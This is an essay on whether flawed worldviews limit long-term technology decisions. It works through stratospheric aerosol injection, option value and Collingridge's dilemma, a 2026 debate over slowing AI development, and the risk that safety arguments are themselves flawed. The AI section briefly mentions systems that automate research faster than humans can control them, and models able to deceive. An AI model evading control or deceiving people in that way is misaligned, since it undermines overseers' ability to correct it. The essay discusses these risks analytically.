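# Do present worldviews limit the quality of long-term decisions about technology?

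## What a worldview is, and what makes a decision good

A worldview is a person's or group's overall picture of what exists, how it works, where it is heading, what is valuable and how to act. People rely on such a picture when they make decisions about powerful technologies, and it always has gaps, errors and inconsistencies. Philosophers, decision theorists and forecasting researchers have each studied some part of the question of whether these flaws limit how good the decisions can be. The question matters most for technologies whose effects may last for centuries.

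For example, a government might have to decide whether a company may spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. This technique, stratospheric aerosol injection, is the best-studied form of solar radiation modification, the deliberate reflection of sunlight back into space. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, October 2026) reports that nobody yet does this on a scale that could cool the Earth. The British government does not favour deployment and has no plans for it, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 note from POST, Parliament's science office. But a request for a permit is easy to imagine, because the start-up Stardust Solutions raised 60 million dollars in October 2025 to develop the technique, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation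 modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

The officials who receive it will find that the physics of cooling is fairly well understood, but almost everything around it is less so. Sustaining one degree of cooling would take roughly as much sulfur dioxide each year as Mount Pinatubo released in 1991, according to *Solar radiation modification*, a 2025 briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The particles last one to three years, so the spraying would have to continue, possibly for many decades or even centuries. Nobody would know at the start how long, because that depends on how fast countries cut emissions and on uncertain features of the climate. If the spraying stopped, the climate would return within one or two decades to roughly the state it would have been in without it, which would be dangerously fast if the spraying had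 been masking a lot of warming. Erbach infers that stopping would be a problem even if harmful side effects came to light, and adds that a full assessment of the risks may be impossible before large-scale use. The officials would therefore be committing later people, who will know more than they do, to a program that is hard to stop.

### Seven components, and how each enters the case

In *World Views*, Aerts, Apostel and colleagues (1994) offer a way to analyze such a picture. They came from physics, philosophy, engineering, sociology and psychiatry, and they compared their task to that of early mapmakers, who relied on sailors' and merchants' reports that were often incomplete, contradictory or invented. They hold that every worldview has to deal with seven questions, all of which come up over the permit.

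1. What is the world like, and how does it work? The officials need a model of the stratosphere and the monsoon, and also of the states that might send up aircraft of their own. To describe is already to select: the colour of a rocket does not matter to its trajectory, but it may matter to someone who has to identify it. An official who describes the climate by its average temperature has left out rainfall, which would not respond to spraying in the same way.
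2. Why is it like that? Greenhouse gases cause the warming and the particles would only mask it, so the oceans would go on acidifying. There is a social "why" too. Emissions are still rising after more than thirty years of international climate action. An official who blames slow technology may think that spraying buys time, while one who blames weak political will may expect it to weaken that will further, a worry that POST also records.
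3. How do we feel about this world, and how do we assess it? Someone has to weigh fewer wildfires in one region against a shift of rainfall in another. Aerts and colleagues suspect that values may not form a single ranking, since one can stand above another by some criteria and below it by others.
4. How should we act? The EU insists on the precautionary principle here (roughly, that a serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved it). The Royal Society allows for a different rule, under which policymakers might one day judge spraying the less bad of two bad options. Two officials could agree on every fact about the climate and still part company at this point.
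5. What futures are open, and by what criteria do we choose among them? In the milder scenario emissions fall, and spraying only holds the temperature down until they have fallen far enough. Even that might take more than a hundred years. In the other, climate policy falls short and the spraying continues indefinitely. Which one comes about depends partly on the politics of people not yet born.
6. How do we build our picture of the world? Here, mostly with climate models that do not explicitly represent the small-scale behaviour of aerosols and clouds. Researchers check them against volcanic eruptions, which disturb the stratosphere for a year or two, not for a century. Recent estimates of how much material a given amount of cooling requires differ by more than a factor of two.
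7. Which partial answers do we start from? Officials inherit treaty practice, such as the de facto moratorium on outdoor activities under the Convention on Biological Diversity, along with the habits of their ministry and whatever they absorbed as children about leaving nature alone.

The answers depend on each other. Nobody can say how long the spraying would last (question five) without a view of why emissions have not fallen (question two).

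In 1994, Aerts and colleagues defined a worldview as "a coherent collection of concepts and theorems" that lets people form a global image of the world. By this definition, a worldview can't be incoherent. Yet they also observe that vague and contradictory fragments of worldviews still influence how people live. They seem to be describing an ideal in the definition and what people actually think in the observation. What people actually think matters for judging real decisions, so "worldview" here means the picture of the world people have, coherent or not.

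### How a worldview leads to action

Vidal (2007), in *An Enduring Philosophical Agenda*, rearranges the questions to make the route to action easier to see. Prediction comes first and yields several possible futures. Someone then has to choose among them, which requires values, and principles of action turn those values into plans. Vidal borrows a diagram by Francis Heylighen from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In the diagram, an agent has goals, gathers information about its surroundings, uses a model of causes to anticipate events, and acts to counter disturbances that would keep it from reaching them. Vidal is struck by how central values are in the diagram, since they determine both which information the agent looks for and what it does.

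A spraying programme would be a loop of this kind. Operators would measure the temperature, compare it with a target, and send up more or fewer particles. Climate science could help them decide how many to send up and could describe what life would be like at each possible target, but it could not tell them which target to choose. The return signal would also be poor because, as Erbach notes, the effects of spraying are hard to distinguish from natural variability.

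Vidal concludes that everyone needs a worldview in order to act, even an unconscious and naive one. He extends the point to bacteria, which sense their surroundings, keep a chemical trace of the past and move towards food, though he grants that this example shows the limits of the concept. If a bacterium has a worldview, then having one is no achievement, and Vidal's argument shows only that officials will act from some worldview. It doesn't show whether a better worldview would lead them to act better.

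A scientific theory or model covers a specific phenomenon, whereas a worldview, on Vidal's account, covers everything important to a person. Aerts and colleagues add that a worldview must not contradict known experimental facts but is not the same as those facts. For example, a theory of aerosol chemistry could be flawless without answering whether anyone should spray aerosols into the atmosphere.

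Values are only one part of a worldview. Two governments might rank every possible harm identically and still decide differently on the permit, because one expects international cooperation to last a century and the other expects it to last twenty years.

Ideology is harder to separate from a worldview. Aerts and colleagues accept that every worldview contains ideological elements, since it has to include political action. Vidal treats ideologies as worldviews, but calls a worldview "philosophical" only if it meets standards of rationality, open discussion and the widest possible view. On that account, the two differ in how their holders treat objections. An official who would ban spraying whatever the evidence showed is being ideological in this sense, but one who imposes the same ban and states what would lead her to lift it is not necessarily doing so.

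### Three ways a worldview can be defective

An incomplete worldview lacks facts, possibilities or arguments that bear on the decision. A mistaken one contains falsehoods. A fragmented one has parts that are not connected or not consistent, either within one mind or across a group that decides together. Vidal lists what he calls objective criteria for preferring one philosophical worldview to another, and they line up with these defects rather well: fit with the natural sciences, the range of questions it answers, and internal coherence. (His later book, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), adds a battery of tests for such comparisons.)

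A worldview can have one defect without the others. Vidal describes the scientific worldview as coherent but incomplete, since it offers no answers about value or action, and religious worldviews as tending to be complete but incoherent. These are broad generalizations. He also warns that a system can be very coherent and still far from reality, which would make it mistaken but not fragmented.

Fragmentation is the hardest to isolate, because two contradictory factual beliefs cannot both be true, so an inconsistent picture of the facts is always mistaken too. A clean example needs true beliefs that nobody has connected. A minister might know that spraying, once begun, has to continue for decades and that a sudden stop would bring rapid warming. She also knows that under her country's law the agency in charge loses its budget after ten years unless parliament renews it. She learned one fact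 from a climate briefing and the other from the treasury, and she has never thought about them together. She believes nothing false and, we can suppose, lacks no relevant fact. Yet she signs a permit for the spraying without seeing that rapid warming could follow if parliament does not renew the budget.

It's fair to say that the minister lacks the argument that connects the two facts, so the line between fragmented and incomplete is not perfectly sharp. But the remedy differs, because putting two files side by side would help her and new research would not.

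### Good decisions and good results

It is tempting to judge the permit by what happens afterwards. A pair of bets shows why that goes wrong. It takes two terms: a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and the expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Suppose a gambler wins £100 if a fair die lands on one to five, and loses £100 if it lands on six. Her credence in a six is 1/6, so the expected value of her bet is 5/6 × £100 − 1/6 × £100, or about £67. A second gambler stakes his £300,000 house on the same throw to win £10,000 if it lands on six. The expected value of his bet is 1/6 × £10,000 − 5/6 × £300,000, or about minus £248,000. If the die lands on six, she loses £100 and he wins £10,000, but her bet was still sound (assuming she could afford it) and his was still foolish.

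Decision quality is how well someone chooses given what could be known at the time, regardless of how things turn out. A government that studies the evidence carefully before permitting the spraying decides better than one that signs without reading. This is true even if the first government sees the rains fail through a mechanism that no one could have discovered beforehand, and the second is lucky.

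Because a decision is judged by what "could be known", a government that never opened the Royal Society's briefing cannot defend its choice by pointing out that it followed from what the government believed. This standard also creates a problem for anyone who blames bad decisions on limited worldviews, because a gap that nobody at the time could have filled does not make the decision worse in this sense, even if it spoils the result. Such a gap does lower the value of the best choice available, since a government with better knowledge could have found a better option. Gaps, errors and missed connections that someone could have repaired at the time do count against the decision.

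Predictability is how far the evidence supports some probabilities over others. It doesn't require certainty: nobody knows how a fair die will land, but the evidence that each face has a 1/6 chance is excellent. Some outcomes of a choice to spray are easier to predict than others. There is robust evidence that coordinated spraying would lower the average global temperature, but policymakers cannot yet reliably use models to predict its effects on particular regions.

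For the choice itself, the question is what the government will decide. Given the British government's stated position, we can safely predict that it will refuse this year, but the consequences of refusing in a warming world are much less clear. A decision can also be hard to predict when everyone understands its effects, as when a parliament is evenly split over a measure. Over long periods, predicting consequences also involves predicting choices, because the outcome of today's permit depends on later decisions. For example, how long the spraying lasts depends partly on what future governments do about emissions.

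### What is at stake beyond one permit

Similar questions arise for any transformative technology, one that changes the basic conditions of human life as much as farming or industry did. Whether spraying would qualify is arguable. The questions matter most where there is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A cooling programme that collapsed and caused famine on two continents would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding priority in the most important decisions. People who hold either view have particular reason to care how much anyone can foresee.

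One of three claims that need testing is that decisions of this kind must rest on present understanding. The Royal Society observes that policymakers often need an answer in weeks or months, while the research takes years, and Aerts and colleagues note that people continually have to act on incomplete, uncertain and even contradictory information. But a permit decision is less urgent than an emergency. The government might refuse for now or allow a small trial, though it isn't obvious how far either option would reduce its reliance on its current beliefs.

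Another claim is that defects in present understanding make these decisions worse and harder to predict. The example of the minister with her two files makes this plausible for one defect in one invented case, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is or how often it occurs. The last claim is that all this changes what anyone can argue about the long-term future, because an argument for acting now to help people centuries from now needs some reason to think the act will help them.

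## Whether such decisions must rest on present understanding

"Decisions about powerful technologies must rest on present understanding" can mean two things. The weak claim is that people can use only the understanding available when they decide. The strong claim is that the decision cannot wait for better understanding. People easily confuse the two because in conversation they express both as "we have to go on what we know".

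The weak claim is nearly trivial, since an official who rules on a spraying permit in 2026 can't consult the climate models of 2060. "Available" has to be read in the same way as "could be known" in the test of a good decision, so it includes what the official doesn't yet know but could find out with two phone calls.

The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak one. Suppose a surgeon suspects a tumour. Anything she does at nine o'clock rests on what she knows then, but she can order a scan at nine, and if she operates at noon, she will base the operation on the results. The weak claim is true throughout the morning, yet the operation doesn't rest on her nine o'clock understanding. Her choice to scan first does rest on it, because she had to judge without the scan that the patient could safely wait three hours and that the scan would probably be informative.

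One nontrivial consequence of the weak claim is that even a decision to wait must rest on present understanding. A government that shelves a permit until 2035 bases that decision on its understanding of the world in 2026, and it may be wrong about what will be lost by waiting or how much anyone will learn from the delay. The strong claim needs evidence about both in each case.

### Forecasts that policy already contains

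The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, in effect answers the objection that governments shouldn't act on pictures of the remote future by pointing out that they already do. He lists policy areas with long time horizons, including climate change, nuclear waste disposal, biodiversity, population policy and research funding, and observes that arguments in these areas often rely on unstated assumptions about where humanity is heading. For example, an engineer who wants a nuclear waste repository that needs no guards for ten thousand years is assuming that today's institutions may not last, while one who would rather keep the waste at the surface for a century is assuming that people in the next century will be richer and better at dealing with it. Both can make these assumptions without ever having thought about "the future of humanity". Bostrom wants such assumptions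 stated openly so that people can criticise them.

*Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) describes how, in nanotechnology's early years, knowledgeable people came to agree that it would transform privacy, work, security, health and even human cognition, while still disagreeing about how to define it. Anyone who set research policy by that consensus was relying on a forecast about a technology that had no agreed definition.

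This shows that long-range assumptions are common, but not that they are good. Bostrom himself says that needing a realistic picture of the future doesn't mean we can have one. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* similarly says that people who can alter the climate and destroy the planet can no longer escape responsibility for thinking about the long term, but that this responsibility doesn't give them the ability to do it.

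Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who both worked on science policy, argued at a US government workshop in September 2000 that preparing for innovation "does not require accurate prediction". Their paper, *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, criticises two beliefs that they think keep social outcomes out of research policy. One is that science must be free to choose its own direction. The other is that nobody can prepare for innovation because nobody can predict where it will go, an argument they call irrelevant. Preparation, they say, requires a base of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and resilient institutions that can adapt in time. They propose case histories of how societies responded to earlier technologies, a database that tracks nanotechnology as it develops, organised communication between scientists and the public, and an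 assessment process that brings researchers, policymakers and citizens together while the technology is still taking shape.

Bostrom answers that every item on their list relies on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will apply to future situations. Watching the present helps only if present trends are stable or otherwise indicate what will happen next. Knowing which institutions will prove resilient requires a nontrivial forecast. He thinks that in a strict sense all meaningful decisions involve prediction, even lifting a glass because you expect the drink to quench your thirst.

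Bostrom is right about this, but his reply proves less than it seems to. Crow and Sarewitz denied the need for *accurate* prediction, whereas Bostrom treats them as an example of the view that we can do without prediction altogether. Their paper contains quite a few forecasts. They suggest that the first useful nanotechnologies may be sensors, and that if sensors let insurers tell a client who will have a fatal heart attack in middle age from one who will live to 105, the sharing of risk on which insurance depends could break down. They want the case histories partly to anticipate how societies will respond. They seem to prefer coarse, conditional forecasts to detailed ones, and coarse forecasts are often enough. A town that keeps a fire brigade is predicting that there will be fires and that water will put them out, but it doesn't need to predict which houses will burn.

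What remains of the disagreement concerns mistakes that leave nobody in a position to adapt. Bostrom accepts flexible plans and quick reactions as part of the answer, but he thinks there may be traps that people can avoid only by seeing them ahead of time. A fire brigade gets better by studying the fires it handled badly. If the first fire burns down the whole town, the brigade's ability to learn is worth nothing, and only a forecast would have helped. An existential catastrophe is a fire of this kind. (Whether anyone can make such forecasts well is an empirical matter, with a record of its own.)

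### What waiting is worth

How much would better understanding be worth to someone who could wait for it? The statistician I. J. Good gave a general answer in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Take a person who maximises expected value and revises her credences by the rules of probability. For her, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and it raises that value whenever some possible finding would lead her to a better choice. In symbols:

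$$E\big[\max_a E(v_a \mid e)\big] \ge \max_a E(v_a)$$

The left-hand side is the average value of picking the best act after seeing the evidence *e*, and the right-hand side is the value of picking the best act *a* now. She could always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway, so the left side can't be smaller.

Evidence about a technology is rarely free, though, because someone has to wait for it. Suppose a technology will turn out to be worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −300 with probability 0.2, that leaving it alone is worth 0, and that nobody can recall it once it is out. Deploying it now is worth

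$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 20.$$

If the only options were now or never, a decider who goes by expected value should go ahead. But suppose she can also wait, at a cost of 10, and the wait reveals the truth. She then deploys the technology if it is good and drops it if it is bad:

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 - 10 = 70.$$

Waiting is worth 50 more than acting. The whole gain comes from the one case in five in which acting would have lost her 300.

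Two papers of 1974 explain why an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss this. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the development of wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. An analyst who works only with average payoffs will compare 20 now with the same 20 later, less the cost of the delay. She values waiting at 10, so she builds. She has ignored that whoever decides later will know more, and can use that knowledge only if they haven't yet built. In the example, this omission undervalues waiting by 60, the difference between a wait that reveals the truth and one that teaches nothing. That difference is a form of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open so that someone can make it later with better knowledge. Henry concluded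 that people who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

Irreversibility matters here as much as danger does. Suppose the decider could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble, so that she would lose 30 in the bad case instead of 300. Acting now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting, because she would lose less on average by learning about the technology through use than by waiting to learn about it. The two options are worth the same when the loss in the bad case is 50.

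It isn't always obvious which option is irreversible. A government that refuses the spraying permit can still grant it later, but species that die out as the planet warms in the meantime don't come back. Both supporters and opponents of the permit can therefore appeal to Arrow and Fisher.

The example also favours waiting, because it assumes that the delay settles the question completely. Suppose the delay only buys a test that gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether the technology is good or bad, and that the decider deploys if the technology passes. Waiting is then worth 80*a* − 60(1 − *a*) − 10, or 140*a* − 70. If the test is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 42, about twice the value of acting. At around 64%, waiting and acting are worth the same. Below about 57%, a failed test wouldn't be reason enough to stop, so the test can't change her decision and waiting for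 it only loses 10.

Then there is the rest of the world. Suppose that a rival deploys the same technology during the wait with probability *r*, before anyone knows the truth, and that our decider lives with the results exactly as if she had deployed it herself. In that event she has the original gamble, worth 20, and she has paid 10 for nothing. Waiting is now worth

$$(1-r) \times 70 + r \times 10 = 70 - 60r,$$

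which is more than 20 as long as *r* is below 5/6. That threshold is surprisingly high. Even if the rival is twice as likely as not to get there first, she should wait.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is no more dangerous than she is. If the rival has a 40% chance of disaster instead of 20%, its gamble is worth −60. Waiting is then worth 70 − 140*r*, and is the better choice only if *r* is below 5/14, or about 36%. So an argument for racing can rest on a rival that is only moderately likely, provided it is careless, and people in a race tend to think that the other side is careless.

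Finally, waiting may teach nothing, in which case it is worth 10 and she should act. If *q* is the chance that the wait reveals the truth, and the rival is as careful as she is, waiting is worth

$$10 + 60q(1-r),$$

and it wins when *q*(1 − *r*) is above 1/6. An even chance of learning the truth, for example, justifies waiting until the rival's chance of going first reaches two in three.

The numbers are invented, and the decider starts with a complete list of outcomes and their probabilities, which real deciders usually lack. The example still shows what a defender of the strong claim has to argue. She needs to show that the decider would learn too little by waiting, that the decider would lose too much, or that someone worse would act in the meantime. It isn't enough that the technology looks good on present evidence, since that was true here from the start.

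### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gives the best-known reason to doubt that waiting teaches much. While a technology is young, people could change its course fairly easily, but they can't foresee its social effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is so embedded in the economy and society that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the usual reason the effects are hard to foresee: an early technology is still in flux, and its effects become evident only as people build it, deploy it, scale it up and arrange other things around it.

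In terms of the worked example, the decider learns the truth by using the technology rather than by waiting. If she waits without deploying it, she loses 10 and learns nothing, but she may be unable to withdraw it once she has deployed it to learn. Stratospheric spraying seems to fit this pattern rather well, given Erbach's remark that it may be impossible to assess the risks fully before large-scale use.

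Sometimes using a technology doesn't reveal the mistake either. Collingridge calls one example the hedging circle, which Genus and Stirling illustrate with energy planning in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Planners fear a shortage, so they forecast high demand and build big power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. Demand grows as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right to build.

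Collingridge proposed favouring decisions that are easy to correct instead of trying to predict social effects better. He called a decision corrigible if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and put it right at little expense. He defined the "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because there is less money to lose. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that the wrong choice makes little difference to the final result. And he wanted several technical options kept alive. Many small units leave more room to change course than a few enormous ones, though society gives up some economies of scale. In the worked example, these measures correspond to reducing the possible loss from 300 to below 50, which makes learning by doing the better policy.

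Choosing corrigible technologies requires someone to predict which ones will be corrigible, an objection Bostrom made to Crow and Sarewitz. Collingridge has a partial answer. Genus and Stirling note that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may concern a whole class of similar decisions, and that it can exist before anyone understands the particular technology. Collingridge looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. A planner can see at the outset that a project will take fifteen years and need its own infrastructure, even if she doesn't know how it will affect society.

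That answer is much weaker for technologies that cannot be corrected later. A spraying programme can start small, but once it is masking a lot of warming, stopping it would do great harm, however carefully it began. The signs also come from projects that people survived, so they may be of little use in judging a technology whose first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

Other critics doubt that the dilemma is real as it is usually quoted. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), identify three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and question all of them given how science and industry now work together. They also point out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma. Genus and Stirling report a related complaint, that he separated technology from society too sharply. On this view, the choice between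 acting early in ignorance and acting late, when the technology is hard to change, is artificial, because people from many disciplines can work out what a technology is for during its development.

Their own, more political criticism is that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them beforehand or give them real influence against powerful firms and ministries. He did see the danger of leaving the matter to a few experts. In the 1930s the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment produced findings that led to the wrong limit for safe exposure. When a few people dominate a field, decision-makers who wait for the science may have to wait until those people change their minds.

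All this makes the dilemma look more like a tendency than a law. The UCLA article says only that the conditions for knowledge and for control are "often" in tension. Much useful evidence comes from laboratory tests, small trials and experience with similar technologies, before anyone commits to the new one. How much evidence is likely to be available this early, and how long it would take to gather, depends on the technology.

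### What delay costs

Learning enough about a technology's risks can take a very long time. *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* cites an estimate for assessing the risks of just 190 nanomaterials that were already in production. With optimistic assumptions about the hazards and streamlined tests, the work would cost $249 million. Fuller testing, in line with a precautionary approach, would cost almost $1.2 billion and take 34 to 53 years. An industry could perhaps bear that cost, which is about $6 million per material, but the delay is a larger problem because few of the products would still matter by the time the results arrived.

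Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths, if the technology would have saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a very strong version of this argument. He takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means counting only benefits and harms to people who already exist. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) might provide one. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

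As a rough version of the argument, suppose someone has 40 years left to live and success would give her 1,000. If failure kills her at once with probability *p*, going ahead gives her more expected years whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is greater than 40, which holds for any *p* below 96%. Bostrom's more careful models also allow for safety work that lowers the risk over time, a preference for earlier benefits, and the possibility that extra years matter less to a person who already has many. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of the models, he recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

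*Superintelligence 27*, a summary from an online reading group on Bostrom's earlier book, already attributes to him the idea that concern for living people favours speed. But he also made the most famous argument on the other side. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that if future people count as much as present ones, avoiding the loss of the entire future matters far more than reaching it sooner. Delay still loses an unimaginable amount, because vast numbers of people could have lived in each year that civilisation puts off spreading through space. But if a good future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay gives up one part in a hundred million of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves one part in a hundred, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. A utilitarian who accepts this should be willing to wait a very long time for a small gain in safety.

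So the same philosopher, using expected values both times, gets arguments for haste and for patience, largely because he counts different lives. In the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set the impersonal perspective aside for reasons of length, and that working out the best timing all things considered would require bringing it back in. The strong claim is therefore partly about value, since two governments could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a decision can wait.

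Both calculations cover only a delay that someone chooses and later ends. A pause that becomes a permanent ban gives up the whole benefit, and one that breaks down halfway may leave the least careful developer ahead.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

The current argument over AI development depends on these same quantities. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI systems which automate AI research might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a pause. Their reason was that society may need "the option to buy time", which is nearly an explicit appeal to option value. The obstacle they named is the intense pressure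 on every company and country not to slow down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers, in his view, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they have, and that an extra year or two of work on making AI systems reliably pursue their intended aims could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, *q* was close to zero in 2023 and has since become large. This would fit the pattern Collingridge described, since the informative evidence arrived only once the technology was powerful and the industry around it enormous.

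In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He instead proposes a legal waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though its smaller-scale research continues.

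The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would gain very little time. He estimates that the waiting period would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's postponement of its training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Both figures are medians from his group's model, with wide uncertainty, and he suspects the second is slightly too low. He disagrees more deeply about how long the learning will take. He thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

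ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They learn from American models and reuse methods that American laboratories have already proved, so a slowdown in the US would give them less to learn from and reuse. The article concludes that the US could restrict its own companies without necessarily losing its lead. That is a reason to think a rival is less likely to overtake during a wait of some months, and so to lower *r*. It is much less reassuring for a wait of years, which is what Lifland has in mind.

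Beijing doesn't seem likely to wait as well. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. Amodei does have an interest, since his company had gone public eleven days before the second essay. That is a reason to check his claims about what people would learn from a slowdown, but it doesn't show that they are false. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, raised the more awkward problem that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a plan to wait at the dangerous point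 needs a way to identify that point.

The danger of losing the AI race dominates discussion in Washington. President Trump rejected the first call for a slowdown within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote to Congress that America must win the global competition, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). As the threshold of 5/6 showed, a high chance that China deploys first doesn't settle the matter by itself. The argument also requires China to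 be considerably more dangerous with the technology than the US. Amodei argues that it matters which country gets the technology first, but says the US should still seek cooperation with China on safety.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any slowdown. They have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes as a permanent ban on superintelligence. A permanent ban would settle the question without waiting for better knowledge. In the worked example, a ban yields 0 with certainty. That is better than deploying at once only if the chance of disaster is above one in four, and better than waiting only for someone who expects to learn very little or thinks disaster is almost certain.

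## Incomplete and mistaken worldviews: wrong models and missing considerations

The decision-maker who compared acting with waiting had a complete list of possible outcomes and the correct probability of each. Real officials have neither. Their probabilities may come from a faulty argument, and their list may omit something that would change their minds.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

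Suppose a team of scientists studies stratospheric spraying and puts the risk of a worldwide catastrophe at one in a billion. A minister might simply adopt that figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call this naive, because the scientists have worked out how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. The rules of probability give

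$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A, and ¬A means that the argument is flawed. The scientists have supplied only P(X | A), so the minister has to estimate the rest. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

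$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the minister's total would still be about one in a million, because the refinement wouldn't reduce the chance that they had made a mistake.

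The correction matters only when the calculated probability is extremely low (or extremely high, where it lowers the estimate). Adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw seems, if anything, too low for a long argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten biomedical papers in every thousand if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the cases researchers have examined, even though the sums are simple and a life is at stake. Physicists are probably more careful than hospital staff and biomedical researchers, and have more time to check, but the retraction estimate understates the number of flawed papers, because scientists don't retract all of them.

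An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model includes the asteroid's position and mass, and a decision about whether to allow for the pull of other planets. Errors in calculation happen too. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another team's expected metric ones. If the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model with probability 0.99 and the arithmetic with probability 0.999, the argument is sound with probability 0.988. Most of the doubt comes from the model. In climate science, too, one would look for errors in the model first.

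The hardest number to estimate is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might produce a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the planet. They suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, and that the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They doubt anyone could justify a figure that low without a substantial further argument.

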